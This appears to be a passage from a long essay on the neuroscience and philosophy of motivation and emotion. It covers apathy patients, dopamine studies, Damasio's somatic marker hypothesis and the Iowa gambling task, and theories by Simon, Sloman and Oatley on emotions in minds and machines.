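The empty mind is harder to study, because only the patient can report it. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (2013) describes 13 patients, six with completely blank minds when awake and one with a partly blank mind. The researchers woke them during REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. Four of the 13, including two whose minds were blank by day, reported something on waking, compared with 92 per cent of healthy volunteers. The patients' dreams were short and contained nothing emotional or bizarre. So some people whose minds are blank by day can still produce simple imagery. Some patients may also have passing thoughts by day that they don't notice or remember.

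### Squeezing a grip for money

A patient who ignores rewards may not value them, or may value them but lack the motivation to get them. In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing 13 patients with auto-activation deficit to 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. Parkinson's disease depletes the chemical messenger dopamine in the basal ganglia and often causes apathy.

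In one task, participants squeezed a hand grip as hard as the experimenters told them to. In the other, they could win different amounts of money, depending on how hard they squeezed. To gauge how participants felt about the money, the researchers also measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises when people sweat slightly from excitement.

The patients adjusted their force to instructions as well as the Parkinson's group did, so weak muscles could not explain their behaviour. Their skin also responded to the money as it did in the Parkinson's group. But unlike that group, they did not squeeze harder when there was more money to win. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage had disconnected movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

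If that is right, evaluating a reward and being motivated by it are separate processes in the brain. The response that survived was emotional, not a neutral belief about how much money was on offer, so this is not quite Smith's distinction between belief and desire. A creature could apparently have some of the emotion that normally goes with a motive and still not act.

According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, some people with brain injuries talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. Anyone who defines desire by the tendency to act has to accept either that these people don't really want what they say they want, or that the injury blocks a tendency they still have.

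The comparison group in the grip-force study also had a brain disease, so the patients' responses could match that group's without being normal. With 13 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference in skin response. Sweating is also a sign of excitement, which is not quite the same as valuing the money.

Other experiments do support the assumption that healthy people squeeze harder for larger sums. *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* (2026) found this in 29 participants, whether they stood to gain or lose money. Pessiglione and colleagues (2007), in *How the brain translates money into force*, found that people squeezed harder for more money even when they could not report how much was at stake, so reward doesn't seem to require conscious deliberation to increase effort. Damage elsewhere can also weaken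 both responses together. Manohar and Husain (2016), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward*, found this on average for eye speed and pupil size after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

### The patient KD

Drugs that act on dopamine restored much of one patient's motivation. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a man of 41 who had suffered strokes on both sides of the globus pallidus, through which the basal ganglia send much of their output. He had been outgoing and keen on music. After the strokes he lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He never set up his music system after moving to a new flat because he "couldn't be bothered". His IQ was normal, he had no trouble moving, and he did not score as depressed.

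In one test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then had to move his eyes to a target. His pay depended on how soon after the green light he moved:

pay in pence = 150 × e^(−t/100),

where t is the delay in milliseconds. People need about 200 milliseconds to react, so anyone who waited for green could earn only about 20 pence. Someone who guessed when green would come and moved 50 milliseconds after it would earn about 91 pence. But the amber light lasted for an unpredictable time, and moving before green cost 10 pence.

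In 42 per cent of trials, healthy men of about KD's age moved before they could have reacted to the green light. KD did so in 8 per cent. The healthy men also guessed more often as the session went on, but KD did not.

In another test, which had no fines, KD had to look as quickly as possible at a target that appeared on the left or right. Only one side paid, and the paying side changed every 10 to 14 trials. Healthy people moved their eyes slightly faster towards the paying side, but KD was equally fast in both directions.

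KD then took a single dose of levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. During that session, he moved early in 14 per cent of the first hundred trials and 43 per cent of the last hundred. The same dose had no significant effect on the timing or earnings of 12 healthy people in the traffic-light test. KD's apathy improved moderately over the following weeks. His doctors later took him off levodopa, waited four weeks and started him on ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

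| | Early eye movements | Average pay per trial | Speed advantage for the paying side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 42% | 18p | 13 ms |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14p | 1 ms |
| KD on long-term levodopa | 33% | 23p | 36 ms |
| KD after four weeks off drugs | About as before treatment | 14p | Not significant |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 25 ms |

On ropinirole, KD earned as much per trial as the best healthy participant. He talked more spontaneously, took an interest in events around him and found a job. His score on an apathy scale fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is within the normal range.

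KD's intelligence had not been enough to get him to claim a benefit he needed, and a drug that changed his motivation had wide effects on what he did with that intelligence. He probably did not improve through practice alone, because his sensitivity to reward disappeared when he stopped taking levodopa. He may have avoided guessing in the traffic-light test because he disliked risk, but that would not explain his performance on the other test, which carried no penalty.

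Even so, he was one man with partial damage to the globus pallidus. Only the healthy volunteers took levodopa under double-blind conditions, so his expectations may have influenced his recovery. The drug also may not help other patients. Riveros and colleagues report that LD, whose brain damage was in different places, took up to 750 milligrams of levodopa a day with no change in his behaviour.

Adam and colleagues call KD insensitive to reward, but their tests recorded only his eye movements. Before treatment, he may not have valued the money, or he may have valued it without being motivated to act for it, like the patients in the grip-force study. Measuring his skin response would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

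### Wanting and liking

Research on animals suggests that enjoying a reward is also separate from being motivated to get it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that he and his colleagues used to think the two necessarily went together. In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, drugs and other rewards. If so, a rat with less dopamine should enjoy sugar less.

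Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces, since they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Changing dopamine does not reliably change these signs of "liking", according to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of the research. But rats with more dopamine run more eagerly towards something sweet and work harder for food, and blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Berridge calls the motivation that dopamine controls "wanting".

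Addiction gave another reason to doubt that dopamine is pleasure. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive, but addicts don't come to enjoy each dose more or manage with less of the drug. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) points out that they would if dopamine produced pleasure.

"Wanting" in this sense is narrower than desire. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson put the word in quotation marks to mean an urge triggered by cues, such as the sight of food, as distinct from an ordinary desire with a goal one could state. The two can conflict, as when a smoker who is trying to quit still feels the urge to smoke.

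Mice that cannot make dopamine show how much can depend on such an urge. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes how Zhou and Palmiter bred these mice by deleting the gene for an enzyme needed to make dopamine. The mice are born normal, but they eat less and less, become inactive and die at about three weeks. They starve because they fail to start eating, even with food beside them. Restoring dopamine to 10 per cent of normal in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, is enough for them to feed normally and survive.

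The mice also move badly, so they may starve because they can't reach the food or eat it. *Serotonin and Dopamine Mimic Glucose-Induced Reinforcement in C. elegans* cites an experiment that counts against this, in which restoring dopamine production mainly in the lower part of the striatum brought back feeding without improving movement. But the worry is reasonable. Mice that lack one type of dopamine receptor also tend to die young, and *Dopamine Signaling in reward-related behaviors* reports that easy access to tasty food saves them, which suggests that their main problem is movement.

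Researchers still disagree about dopamine's role in motivation. *Putting desire on a budget* (Beeler et al., 2012) discusses experiments by John Salamone in which changing animals' dopamine altered how hard they would work for the food they preferred, but not which food they preferred when all of it was free. On this view, an animal short of dopamine may keep its preferences but put less effort into satisfying them. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) argues that wanting and liking have a common source, because genes that specify a reward must make an animal both work for it and respond emotionally on getting it. That is plausible as an account of evolution, but wanting and liking could still depend on different mechanisms, and damage to one need not destroy the other.

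The human patients do not fit neatly into Berridge's scheme. Habib's police officer had lost his appetite, and he ate food he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as food he used to like, which suggests that his liking had changed as well as his wanting. The mice and the grip-force patients are better evidence that a need or an emotional response can be present without producing action.

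### Ability and its use

The businessman's bridge playing is good evidence that an ability can outlast the motivation to use it. If intelligence means the capacity to solve problems, a person can have it without much drive of their own at the time. This weakens the suggestion that anything intelligent must already have a motive.

However, an examiner who tests that capacity also supplies a goal by setting the problem and, according to Scientific American, has to keep urging the patient to continue. A normal IQ score therefore measures what a patient can do when someone else provides the motivation. Some AI models act only when prompted, and an observer who saw a patient only under those conditions might not notice anything wrong.

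The patients have not lost all motivation either. They still respond to the examiner, which requires some disposition to do what others ask. The professor still did a little teaching and went to board meetings, though he never spoke first at them. He said he felt no liking or enthusiasm for any of it and explained, "I do things just because I ought to". Nagel or Korsgaard could take this as a sign that recognising a reason can motivate someone whose appetites have gone. A Humean could call it a calm passion, or a habit left over from his earlier life. The professor described his teaching as routine, which favours the habit explanation.

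When left alone, these patients use very little of their intelligence, and many report that they stop thinking as well as acting. This is what one would expect if people think in order to reach a goal, such as settling a question. But six of the 13 patients in the dream study had no mental blank, so people can lose much of their self-driven behaviour and still have thoughts. Other patients count compulsively, which is spontaneous mental activity with no obvious purpose.

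So the evidence favours the moderate view that motivation is not part of the ability to reason but strongly influences whether a person reasons at all. It doesn't show whether intelligence could develop without motivation, because all these people acquired their abilities before they lost their motivation. The businessman, for example, learned bridge before the wasp stung him.

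## Do good decisions depend on emotion?

Damage to the basal ganglia can leave people able to reason but barely able to start anything, while damage further forward in the brain sometimes leaves people active but unable to run their lives. The best-known case is a man whom researchers call Elliot, who had damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, after a brain tumour. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), reports that he scored normally or better on tests of attention, working memory, social knowledge and other abilities. Yet he could not plan ahead or make decisions, especially personal ones, and he tended to choose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities.

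The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa found that Elliot and similar patients also had trouble expressing and feeling emotions. Damasio suggested that this loss of emotion caused their bad decisions. If he was right, good reasoning is not enough for good decisions, and a machine without emotions might make some decisions badly however intelligent it was. That would limit its performance whether or not it had goals of its own.

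### How a bodily reaction could guide a choice

In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) described a mechanism that he thought Elliot had lost. A somatic marker is a bodily reaction, learned from past outcomes, that marks an option as good or bad.

Suppose someone once lost their savings in a venture with a charming business partner. According to Damasio, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state that went with it. When another charming person proposes a venture, the investor remembers relevant facts and imagines how things might turn out. At about the same time, the stored link brings back something like the old reaction, perhaps a tight stomach. This marks the imagined outcome as bad, and the investor may drop the idea before weighing its costs and benefits. A reaction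 learned from a success would make an option attractive in the same way. These reactions leave the investor with fewer options to compare.

The body does not have to react every time an emotion influences a decision. In Damasio's "body loop", the heart, gut or muscles change and the brain senses the change. In his "as if body loop", the brain areas that normally register the state of the body take on the pattern that the reaction would have produced, while the body stays the same. Damasio believed that the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but that people may now use the as if loop more often. He also thought that either loop could influence a decision without the person noticing, and that people make many everyday decisions without any feeling.

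Damasio argued that without markers, all the options look about equally good, so a person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and can leave out the lessons of experience. He thought this explained why some patients take a very long time to decide and still choose badly, and he saw impulsive choices as a related pattern.

He and his colleagues first looked for the missing reactions by measuring the electrical conductance of people's skin, as in the grip-force experiment, while showing them pictures. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to loud noises. But they showed no skin response to scenes of social catastrophe or mutilated bodies, while healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did. The injury had apparently spared simple startle but removed reactions that depend on understanding what a picture shows. This fits Damasio's theory, but the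 injury might have caused the emotional loss and the bad decisions separately.

### The Iowa gambling task

The patients did so well on standard tests that researchers needed a new one to detect their problem. In the Iowa gambling task, a player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card wins the player some money, but some also carry a penalty. The player isn't told that the game stops after 100 cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) lists the payoffs card by card. The first ten cards of each deck work out as follows.

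| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A player who draws ten cards from deck A wins $1,000 but pays $1,250 in penalties. On average, players lose $25 a card from decks A and B and gain $25 a card from decks C and D.

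Damasio reports that 44 healthy people tried all the decks for a while and settled on the good ones about halfway through. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing mostly from decks A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Elliot played several times without learning to choose the good decks.

In a later experiment, Damasio's group measured skin conductance during the game. Healthy players began to sweat slightly more in the seconds before they drew from a bad deck. The patients did not, although their skin responded normally when they lost money. Damasio took the response before the draw to be a somatic marker that discouraged the player from choosing that deck. He also considered whether healthy players might work out which decks are bad and sweat because they know, but found this less plausible.

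In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) tried to find out whether players respond to the risky decks before they understand the game. They stopped ten healthy people and six patients at intervals during play and asked what they knew and felt about the game. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about which decks were risky by about the 50th card and a clear understanding by about the 80th. But before they could report a hunch, they seemed to have already started favouring the good decks and sweating more when about to draw from the bad ones. About three of the ten never reached a clear understanding and still played well. Three of the six patients did reach one but kept choosing badly, and they did not sweat more before drawing from the bad decks.

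These three patients are a puzzle for any theory that explains action by belief and desire. They apparently wanted to win and knew which decks would help them do so, but did not act accordingly. A Humean could say that a stronger desire for the $100 wins prevailed. The Iowa group tested a version of this idea by reversing the game, so that the good decks had larger immediate penalties but even larger rewards later. The patients did badly at this too, so neither a special weakness for rewards nor indifference to penalties explains their choices well. Korsgaard could call this a lapse of rationality. Damasio's hypothesis is that such lapses occur because the patients lack the emotional signal that normally helps turn knowledge into a choice.

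### Did the healthy players already know?

The open-ended questions in the 1997 experiment may have missed much of what the players knew, since people often leave out things they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students the original questions and another 20 a more detailed set. The second group rated each deck, said which they would pick if they could use only one, and estimated its wins and losses. From these estimates the researchers calculated what each player should expect from a deck:

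expected result per card = win − (losing cards in ten ÷ 10) × average loss.

Someone with accurate estimates would calculate 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250 = −$25 for deck B and 50 − (1 ÷ 10) × 250 = $25 for deck D.

By the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most students could identify one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Nearly all who chose well also gave estimates that would have justified their choice. The students were more reliable at saying which decks were good than at choosing them. They probably did not learn the game from the detailed questions, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they played.

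Damasio had argued that players must sense which decks are good because nobody can calculate the exact totals while playing. Even people with excellent memories, whom he had asked to keep track, could not give the net figures. But a rough idea of the wins and losses is enough to rank the decks, and Maia and McClelland's students had one. The experiment does not prove that the students used this knowledge because, as Maia and McClelland acknowledge, people may be able to report something when asked without having relied on it when they chose.

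Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005 in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. They said that their theory is about whether an emotional signal is present, and that the signal and the knowledge may both be conscious. They saw the new results as further evidence that people can know the right choice and not make it. They also asked why the patients who understood the game had no skin responses if knowledge produces them.

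Dunn and colleagues call this a retreat from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals. The charge is only partly fair, because Damasio had said in 1996 that markers could be conscious or unconscious. But the 1997 experiment seemed important because players appeared to get the warning before they knew which decks were bad. If they already know, the warning may add nothing.

The two facts in the reply also have other explanations. Dunn and colleagues point out that healthy players who know the best deck may try another to learn more about it. Maia and McClelland suggest that ventromedial damage may disconnect conscious knowledge both from behaviour and from the mechanism that makes people sweat. Patients would then know which deck is best, choose badly and show no skin response, even if the response plays no part in normal choices.

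Research on amnesia complicates the idea that players rely on conscious knowledge. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) describes a study in which amnesic patients sweated more after losses from the bad decks but never learned to avoid them, so an emotional reaction to a loss was evidently not enough. However, that study put a delay between each choice and its result, and in another study without long delays, amnesic patients did learn to choose well. This is some evidence that people can learn the game without being able to recall much about it, though it does not show that they learn from bodily signals.

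### What the skin responses mean

Maia and McClelland did not measure skin conductance, so they could not tell whether a bodily warning came before their students' knowledge. Fernie and Tunney measured both skin conductance and knowledge in 32 people. After about 40 cards, most knew enough to guide their choices, and before then their skin did not respond differently when they were about to draw from a good or a bad deck. Fernie and Tunney add that the difference in skin responses reported in 1997 was never statistically significant.

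They did find that people who eventually showed knowledge of the game had larger skin responses to losses from the bad decks than to losses from the good decks, even before they showed that knowledge. Reacting strongly to a loss may help people learn from it, or people who pay closer attention to their losses may both react more and learn more.

In the original game, the bad decks also have the largest wins and penalties, so a player who sweats more before drawing from them may be responding to the size of the stakes rather than sensing a bad deck. Tomb and colleagues, whose 2002 experiment Dunn and colleagues discuss, changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the largest wins and penalties. People then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, and still preferred them. Damasio's group replied that markers can signal good prospects as well as bad ones. But then the player cannot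 know from sweating alone whether to take a card, and Maia and McClelland note that nobody had found a second bodily signal that would distinguish good prospects from bad.

The skin response may even come after the decision. In a simpler game, monkeys showed skin responses after they had chosen, while they waited for their reward. Some people also learn without a measurable warning. When Crone and colleagues gave 96 students a modified version of the task, only the best-performing third showed larger responses before bad choices. The middle third also learned to choose well, but their skin responses did not differ between the decks.

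Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, reviewed 20 studies of healthy people. Combining results from 15 of them, they found a correlation of r = 0.22 between skin responses before a choice and success in the game. Squaring this figure gives about 0.05, so differences in skin response would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in performance. In the eight studies that compared responses to good and bad decks, the difference was smaller still, at r = 0.10. Both results were statistically significant, and Simonovic and colleagues count them as support for Damasio's hypothesis. But they warn that the studies used inconsistent methods and that publication bias is likely, meaning that studies with positive results had a better chance of being published.

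A weak correlation could still reflect a real influence, because sweating is a crude measure of what the body is doing. It could equally arise because people who understand the game better are more nervous about drawing from a bad deck.

### The order of the cards

In the original game, the bad decks look better than the good ones at first. The running totals from Chiu and Lin's list show how long this lasts for someone who draws from only one deck.

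| Cards drawn | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +$200 | +$200 | +$100 | +$100 |
| 8 | +$150 | +$800 | +$250 | +$400 |
| 9 | $0 | −$350 | +$250 | +$450 |
| 10 | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

Deck B pays $100 eight times before its first penalty, so to do well, a player has to unlearn an early preference for it. The patients may therefore have trouble only with changing a habit after the outcomes change.

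Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in a 2005 study. According to Maia and McClelland, Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage, but changed nothing else. Overall, patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as the comparison group. In earlier work by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in this region learned to touch one pattern on a screen and avoid another. When the experimenters swapped the rules, the patients could say that the rules had changed but did not adapt their behaviour. Both teams also found that patients who had more trouble with such reversals had more trouble in daily life.

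Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that stopping a habit requires a "stop" signal, which is an emotional marker. They also pointed out that many patients with ventromedial damage excel at the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which the correct rule keeps changing. In the gambling task, the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often.

This reply leaves open the possibility that markers help people change habits, but it does not explain the result with the rearranged decks. If patients cannot mark options with the emotions that past outcomes produced, they should struggle to tell good decks from bad ones in any order. Fellows and Farah's result suggests that patients can learn from wins and losses which options are good, but have trouble when a good option turns bad. That is a narrower problem than Damasio described, though it could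 still be very damaging for someone who has to decide when to leave a failing business.

Healthy people do not always play the game as the theory predicts either. Chiu and Lin changed the payoffs so that decks A and C had equally frequent losses, and had 48 students play the game twice. The students preferred B and D, where losses were rare, to A and C, where they were common. Whether a deck gained or lost money overall made no significant difference. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite a review in which 13 of 17 studies found that people chose the losing deck B as often as the winning deck D. They also describe a simple model in which the player stays with a deck after a win and leaves it after a loss. This model fitted people's choices better than one of the standard models, in which players gradually learn what to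 expect from each deck.

If many healthy people are fooled by deck B, success at the game is a doubtful measure of good judgement. The game still detects many kinds of brain damage and psychiatric illness, but partly because a player can fail for many reasons. For example, holding a string of digits in mind makes healthy people play worse and weakens their skin responses before a choice.

### People who get less feedback from their bodies

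Damasio illustrated the body's role in decisions with a squirrel that saw a cat, "was jolted by the body state, and ran". If decisions depend on real changes in the body, people who have lost some of these changes should decide worse. Pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control automatic functions such as heart rate and sweating, removes these responses. Dunn and colleagues report that six people with the disease did better on the gambling task than a healthy comparison group. The group was small, but that does not explain why the result was the opposite of the prediction.

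The researchers who tested these patients argued that the result did not refute Damasio, because feedback from other sources, such as the muscles, was still intact. The patients might also have used the as-if loop. But another study had found less grey matter in brain regions that represent the state of the body in people with this disease, so the as-if loop may also have been partly impaired. People with spinal injuries in the neck, who get much less feedback from their bodies, also played as well as healthy people. However, 20 people with damage to nerves that carry signals to the brain did slightly worse than a comparison group, although by 2006 this study had appeared only in conference abstracts.

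Damasio's defenders can explain almost any negative result by pointing to a route between body and brain that the injury left open. No patient has lost all of these routes and kept a brain healthy enough to play cards, so Dunn and colleagues complain that the theory is very difficult to disprove. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a later article sympathetic to Damasio, reports the defenders' view that none of the challenges is fatal and that other kinds of data support the theory. That may be true, but a theory can survive such tests because it makes few firm predictions about their results.

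In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls regards Damasio's view as a weakened version of William James and Carl Lange's nineteenth-century theory that we feel afraid because we sense our bodies reacting. Rolls describes the brain as evaluating a reward or punishment before the body responds, which would mean that the evaluation does not come from the body. The bodily response could still remind the person of the evaluation or make it harder to ignore, but a direct connection within the brain could do the same.

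### How much of the hypothesis survives

Elliot's case shows that someone can do very well on tests of reasoning and still make ruinous decisions. The dispute over the gambling task does not weaken this evidence, because Damasio's group observed the problem before it had the task. Intelligence tests present problems with right answers, but to choose a business partner, Elliot had to judge which considerations mattered and how much, and then act on that judgement.

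Anything that makes choices needs some way to rank outcomes, like the values in Lewis's formula. The patients kept some of this ability, since they reacted to losses and some could say which decks were bad. Their failure suggests that an evaluation must also control what a person does, and keep doing so when circumstances change.

The evidence does not show that this evaluation has to involve the body or be felt. Damasio himself accepted that the brain can bypass the body through the as-if loop, and can do so unconsciously. Such a marker is much closer to a stored record of how well an option has worked out than to the trembling of a frightened dog. If it still counts as an emotion, the claim that good decisions need emotion means little more than that they need evaluation. Emotional reactions can also make decisions worse. Bechara and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that in certain tasks,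 patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

A machine without feelings might therefore do what a somatic marker does if it scored its options, dropped the worst ones early and revised its scores when results changed. The research on Elliot and similar patients does not rule this out.

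## What do motives and emotions do for a mind with limited time and attention?

The gambling task gave its players one thing to do and plenty of time to do it. Outside the laboratory, a mind also has to decide what to work on, when to stop and what is urgent enough to deal with first. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that computer programs did not think as people do, partly because they faced none of these problems. Unlike the programs of the time, he said, human thinking develops over a lifetime, never entirely loses its connection with feelings, and nearly always serves several motives at once.

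Herbert Simon, who had helped to write some of those programs, agreed that the differences were real. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967), he tried to show how a theory of the mind as an information processor could include emotion and multiple motives, and he left development for another paper. He was writing about people rather than computers, but none of the mechanisms he described requires a brain.

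### Simon's scheduler

Simon assumed that the mind is a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time. He estimated that its processes affect only about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words, in a tenth of a second. He pointed out that people can attend to very little at once. He also thought that parts working at the same time would need a coordinator, which would have to work serially.

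The simplest way to run such a processor is to give it one main goal and divide that into smaller ones. To reach a distant street, for example, you walk a block, cross a road and repeat both until you arrive. A system like this is single-minded because every step serves the main goal, and an animal that worked this way would not live long.

A deer that leaves a wood to look for acorns needs a rule for ending the search, and Simon listed four. The deer can stop when it finds acorns, or when it finds grass that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. It can also settle for the best patch so far when it runs out of time, or give up when it has tried all its usual places. Simon called these last two rules impatience and discouragement, though the first can be as simple as a clock and the second as a list of places.

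If the deer becomes thirsty while eating, it can queue its needs and drink after the meal. Simon noted that a queue works only if the animal can meet all its needs in a small part of its time, and if each need arises well before it becomes critical. Hunger, for example, has to begin while the body still has enough stored food to last through the search. For a regular need such as sleep, a fixed timetable would work as well.

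An animal can also serve several goals with one activity, as when the deer picks a spot with both food and cover. Simon's own example was a gentleman in a dinner jacket who eats legally purchased roast beef with a knife and fork. Simon saw no need to call one of these conditions the goal and the rest side conditions when describing how the man chooses his behaviour.

Now the deer hears a wolf. If it had to finish gathering acorns and finding water before escaping, it would die. Simon therefore added an interrupt system, which must monitor for urgent needs almost continuously during other work and be able to set that work aside. The deer stops eating and runs. Afterwards it may return to the acorns or abandon them.

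Needs inside the body can interrupt in the same way. Simon proposed that a drive grows with the time since the animal last satisfied it, that it usually grows faster if the body stores less of what it needs, and that it becomes urgent at some threshold. He gave no formula, but the simplest one that fits is

drive = rate × hours since the need was last met.

If thirst rises by 10 units an hour and hunger by 3, and each has a threshold of 60, thirst will interrupt the deer after 6 hours and hunger after 20. Memories can interrupt too, as when someone at the cinema remembers leaving the stove on.

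Simon identified emotion with this interrupt system. A sudden, intense stimulus replaces the current goals with new ones, arouses the body and produces feelings. He thought the change of goals came first, because animals still display emotional behaviour after losing many of the connections between the brain and the nerves that control the heart and gut. This view is closer to Rolls's than to Damasio's. Simon supposed feelings come from sensing the aroused body, and otherwise left them out of his account.

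Simon's theory explains why practice makes people calmer. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road. A skilled cyclist has, in effect, learned a new program for talking while keeping balance, and needs to break off less often. Simon expected emotion to be most common where events are urgent, unexpected and unfamiliar, and he thought other people were the main source of such events.

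This account fits fear and alarm much better than contentment or sorrow, which are seldom urgent. Simon admitted that it probably did not cover the intense emotion people may feel when listening to music.

Simon's theory also offers one way to describe the patients with auto-activation deficit. A question or a request could still prompt them to act, but the retired police officer no longer asked for food when he was hungry. Nobody tested him with the theory in mind, but his case suggests that a person can lose some kinds of interrupt and keep others.

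### Emotions nobody designed

Simon had avoided making claims about machines, but the philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleague Monica Croucher made them in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981). They held that emotions arise when the fulfilment or violation of one motive disturbs the processes that other motives have started.

Sloman and Croucher reasoned that an intelligent robot with many motives, limited resources and a fast-changing environment would need a mechanism to interrupt its slow deliberation when something urgent came up. The mechanism must be fast, so it cannot consider carefully whether each interruption is worthwhile. It will therefore sometimes interrupt at a bad moment, or keep interrupting after the robot has decided to ignore it. The robot would then be in something like an emotional state, although no engineer had put emotions into it. Sloman and Croucher compared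 this to thrashing, which is also not designed in and occurs when an overloaded computer spends most of its effort switching between tasks and gets little done.

*Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) describes a filter that determines which motives get attention. When a motive arises, a quick, rough process assigns it a degree of insistence, which is its power to claim attention. The filter lets through only motives whose insistence is above a threshold, and that threshold can change. In the paper's example, an attack raises the threshold, so a hungry agent may not notice its own motive to approach food.

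Because the process that assigns insistence is crude, a motive can be insistent without being important. A tune stuck in the head is an extreme case. Beaudoin and his colleagues call it "perturbance" when insistent motives keep influencing a person's thinking and the person cannot easily stop them. For example, a mourner may try to work but keep thinking about the person who died. On their account, the mourner's attachment keeps producing motives concerning that person, and it takes a long time to dismantle. Something similar happens in infatuation, while an attachment is forming.

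This theory improves on Simon's account of emotion as interruption, because grief can last for months and may slow a person's thinking without ever quite interrupting it. The theory also gives a mechanical account of how people can have views about their own motives, which Frankfurt thought distinctive of persons. Someone who is infatuated and wishes not to be has such a view but fails to control their motives. Beaudoin and colleagues argue that a mind can notice this failure only if it can monitor and direct its own deliberation, which most animals cannot do.

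But they start by defining an autonomous agent as one that has several top-level motives and can generate new ones, and then work out what else it must contain. They do not derive agency from intelligence. The theory also does not explain where the first motives come from, so it does not answer someone who doubts that a machine could have motives of its own.

### Signals that switch between plans

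An interrupt explains why the deer stops eating, but not why it stays wary for some time after the wolf has gone. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) proposed that emotions both change priorities and maintain the change. Their theory is often called the communicative theory because it treats emotions as based on a kind of signal.

In one theory, the mind is a hierarchy of partly independent processors, each with its own goal. Most messages between processors have content, such as the message that a door has opened, but an emotion signal has none. It spreads through the whole system like a hormone, activating some processors and switching others off. Someone watching television alone who hears a door open is alert at once, before working out who it might be. The signal prepares the person to deal with a burglar without carrying the information that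 there may be one.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird thought emotional signals occur at junctures in a plan, typically when the mind's estimate of the plan's chances of success changes. They listed five basic emotions, each with its own juncture and effect.

| Emotion | What has happened | What the person then tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Smaller goals are being met | Carry on, adjusting the plan as needed |
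| Sadness | A major plan has failed or a goal is lost | Do nothing, or look for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stop, watch closely or escape |
| Anger | Something blocks the current plan | Try harder or attack |
| Disgust | Something tastes or smells wrong | Reject it or withdraw |

The right-hand column usually contains more than one option. An emotion narrows the choice to a few responses, whereas a reflex triggers only one and deliberate planning can consider almost anything. Some philosophers therefore see emotion as an answer to the problem of telling what is relevant. Oatley and Johnson-Laird suggested that fear evolved in animals that had several means of escape and had to choose between freezing, fleeing and fighting.

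Two programmers illustrate the difference between happiness and distress. An experienced programmer who finds a bug usually knows what kind of repair it needs, so the plan survives and the work stays enjoyable. A novice may have no idea what to type when the computer is waiting for input, and starts to wonder whether to give up, whether the effort is worth it and whether others will think them stupid. A small difficulty has put the whole plan in doubt, and the novice becomes anxious or angry.

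People also communicate through emotions. When a baby cries, its parent comes to feed or comfort it. Many of the most intense emotions among adults concern plans they make together, as in marriage or work. An angry face lets a partner know that something has gone wrong with a shared plan.

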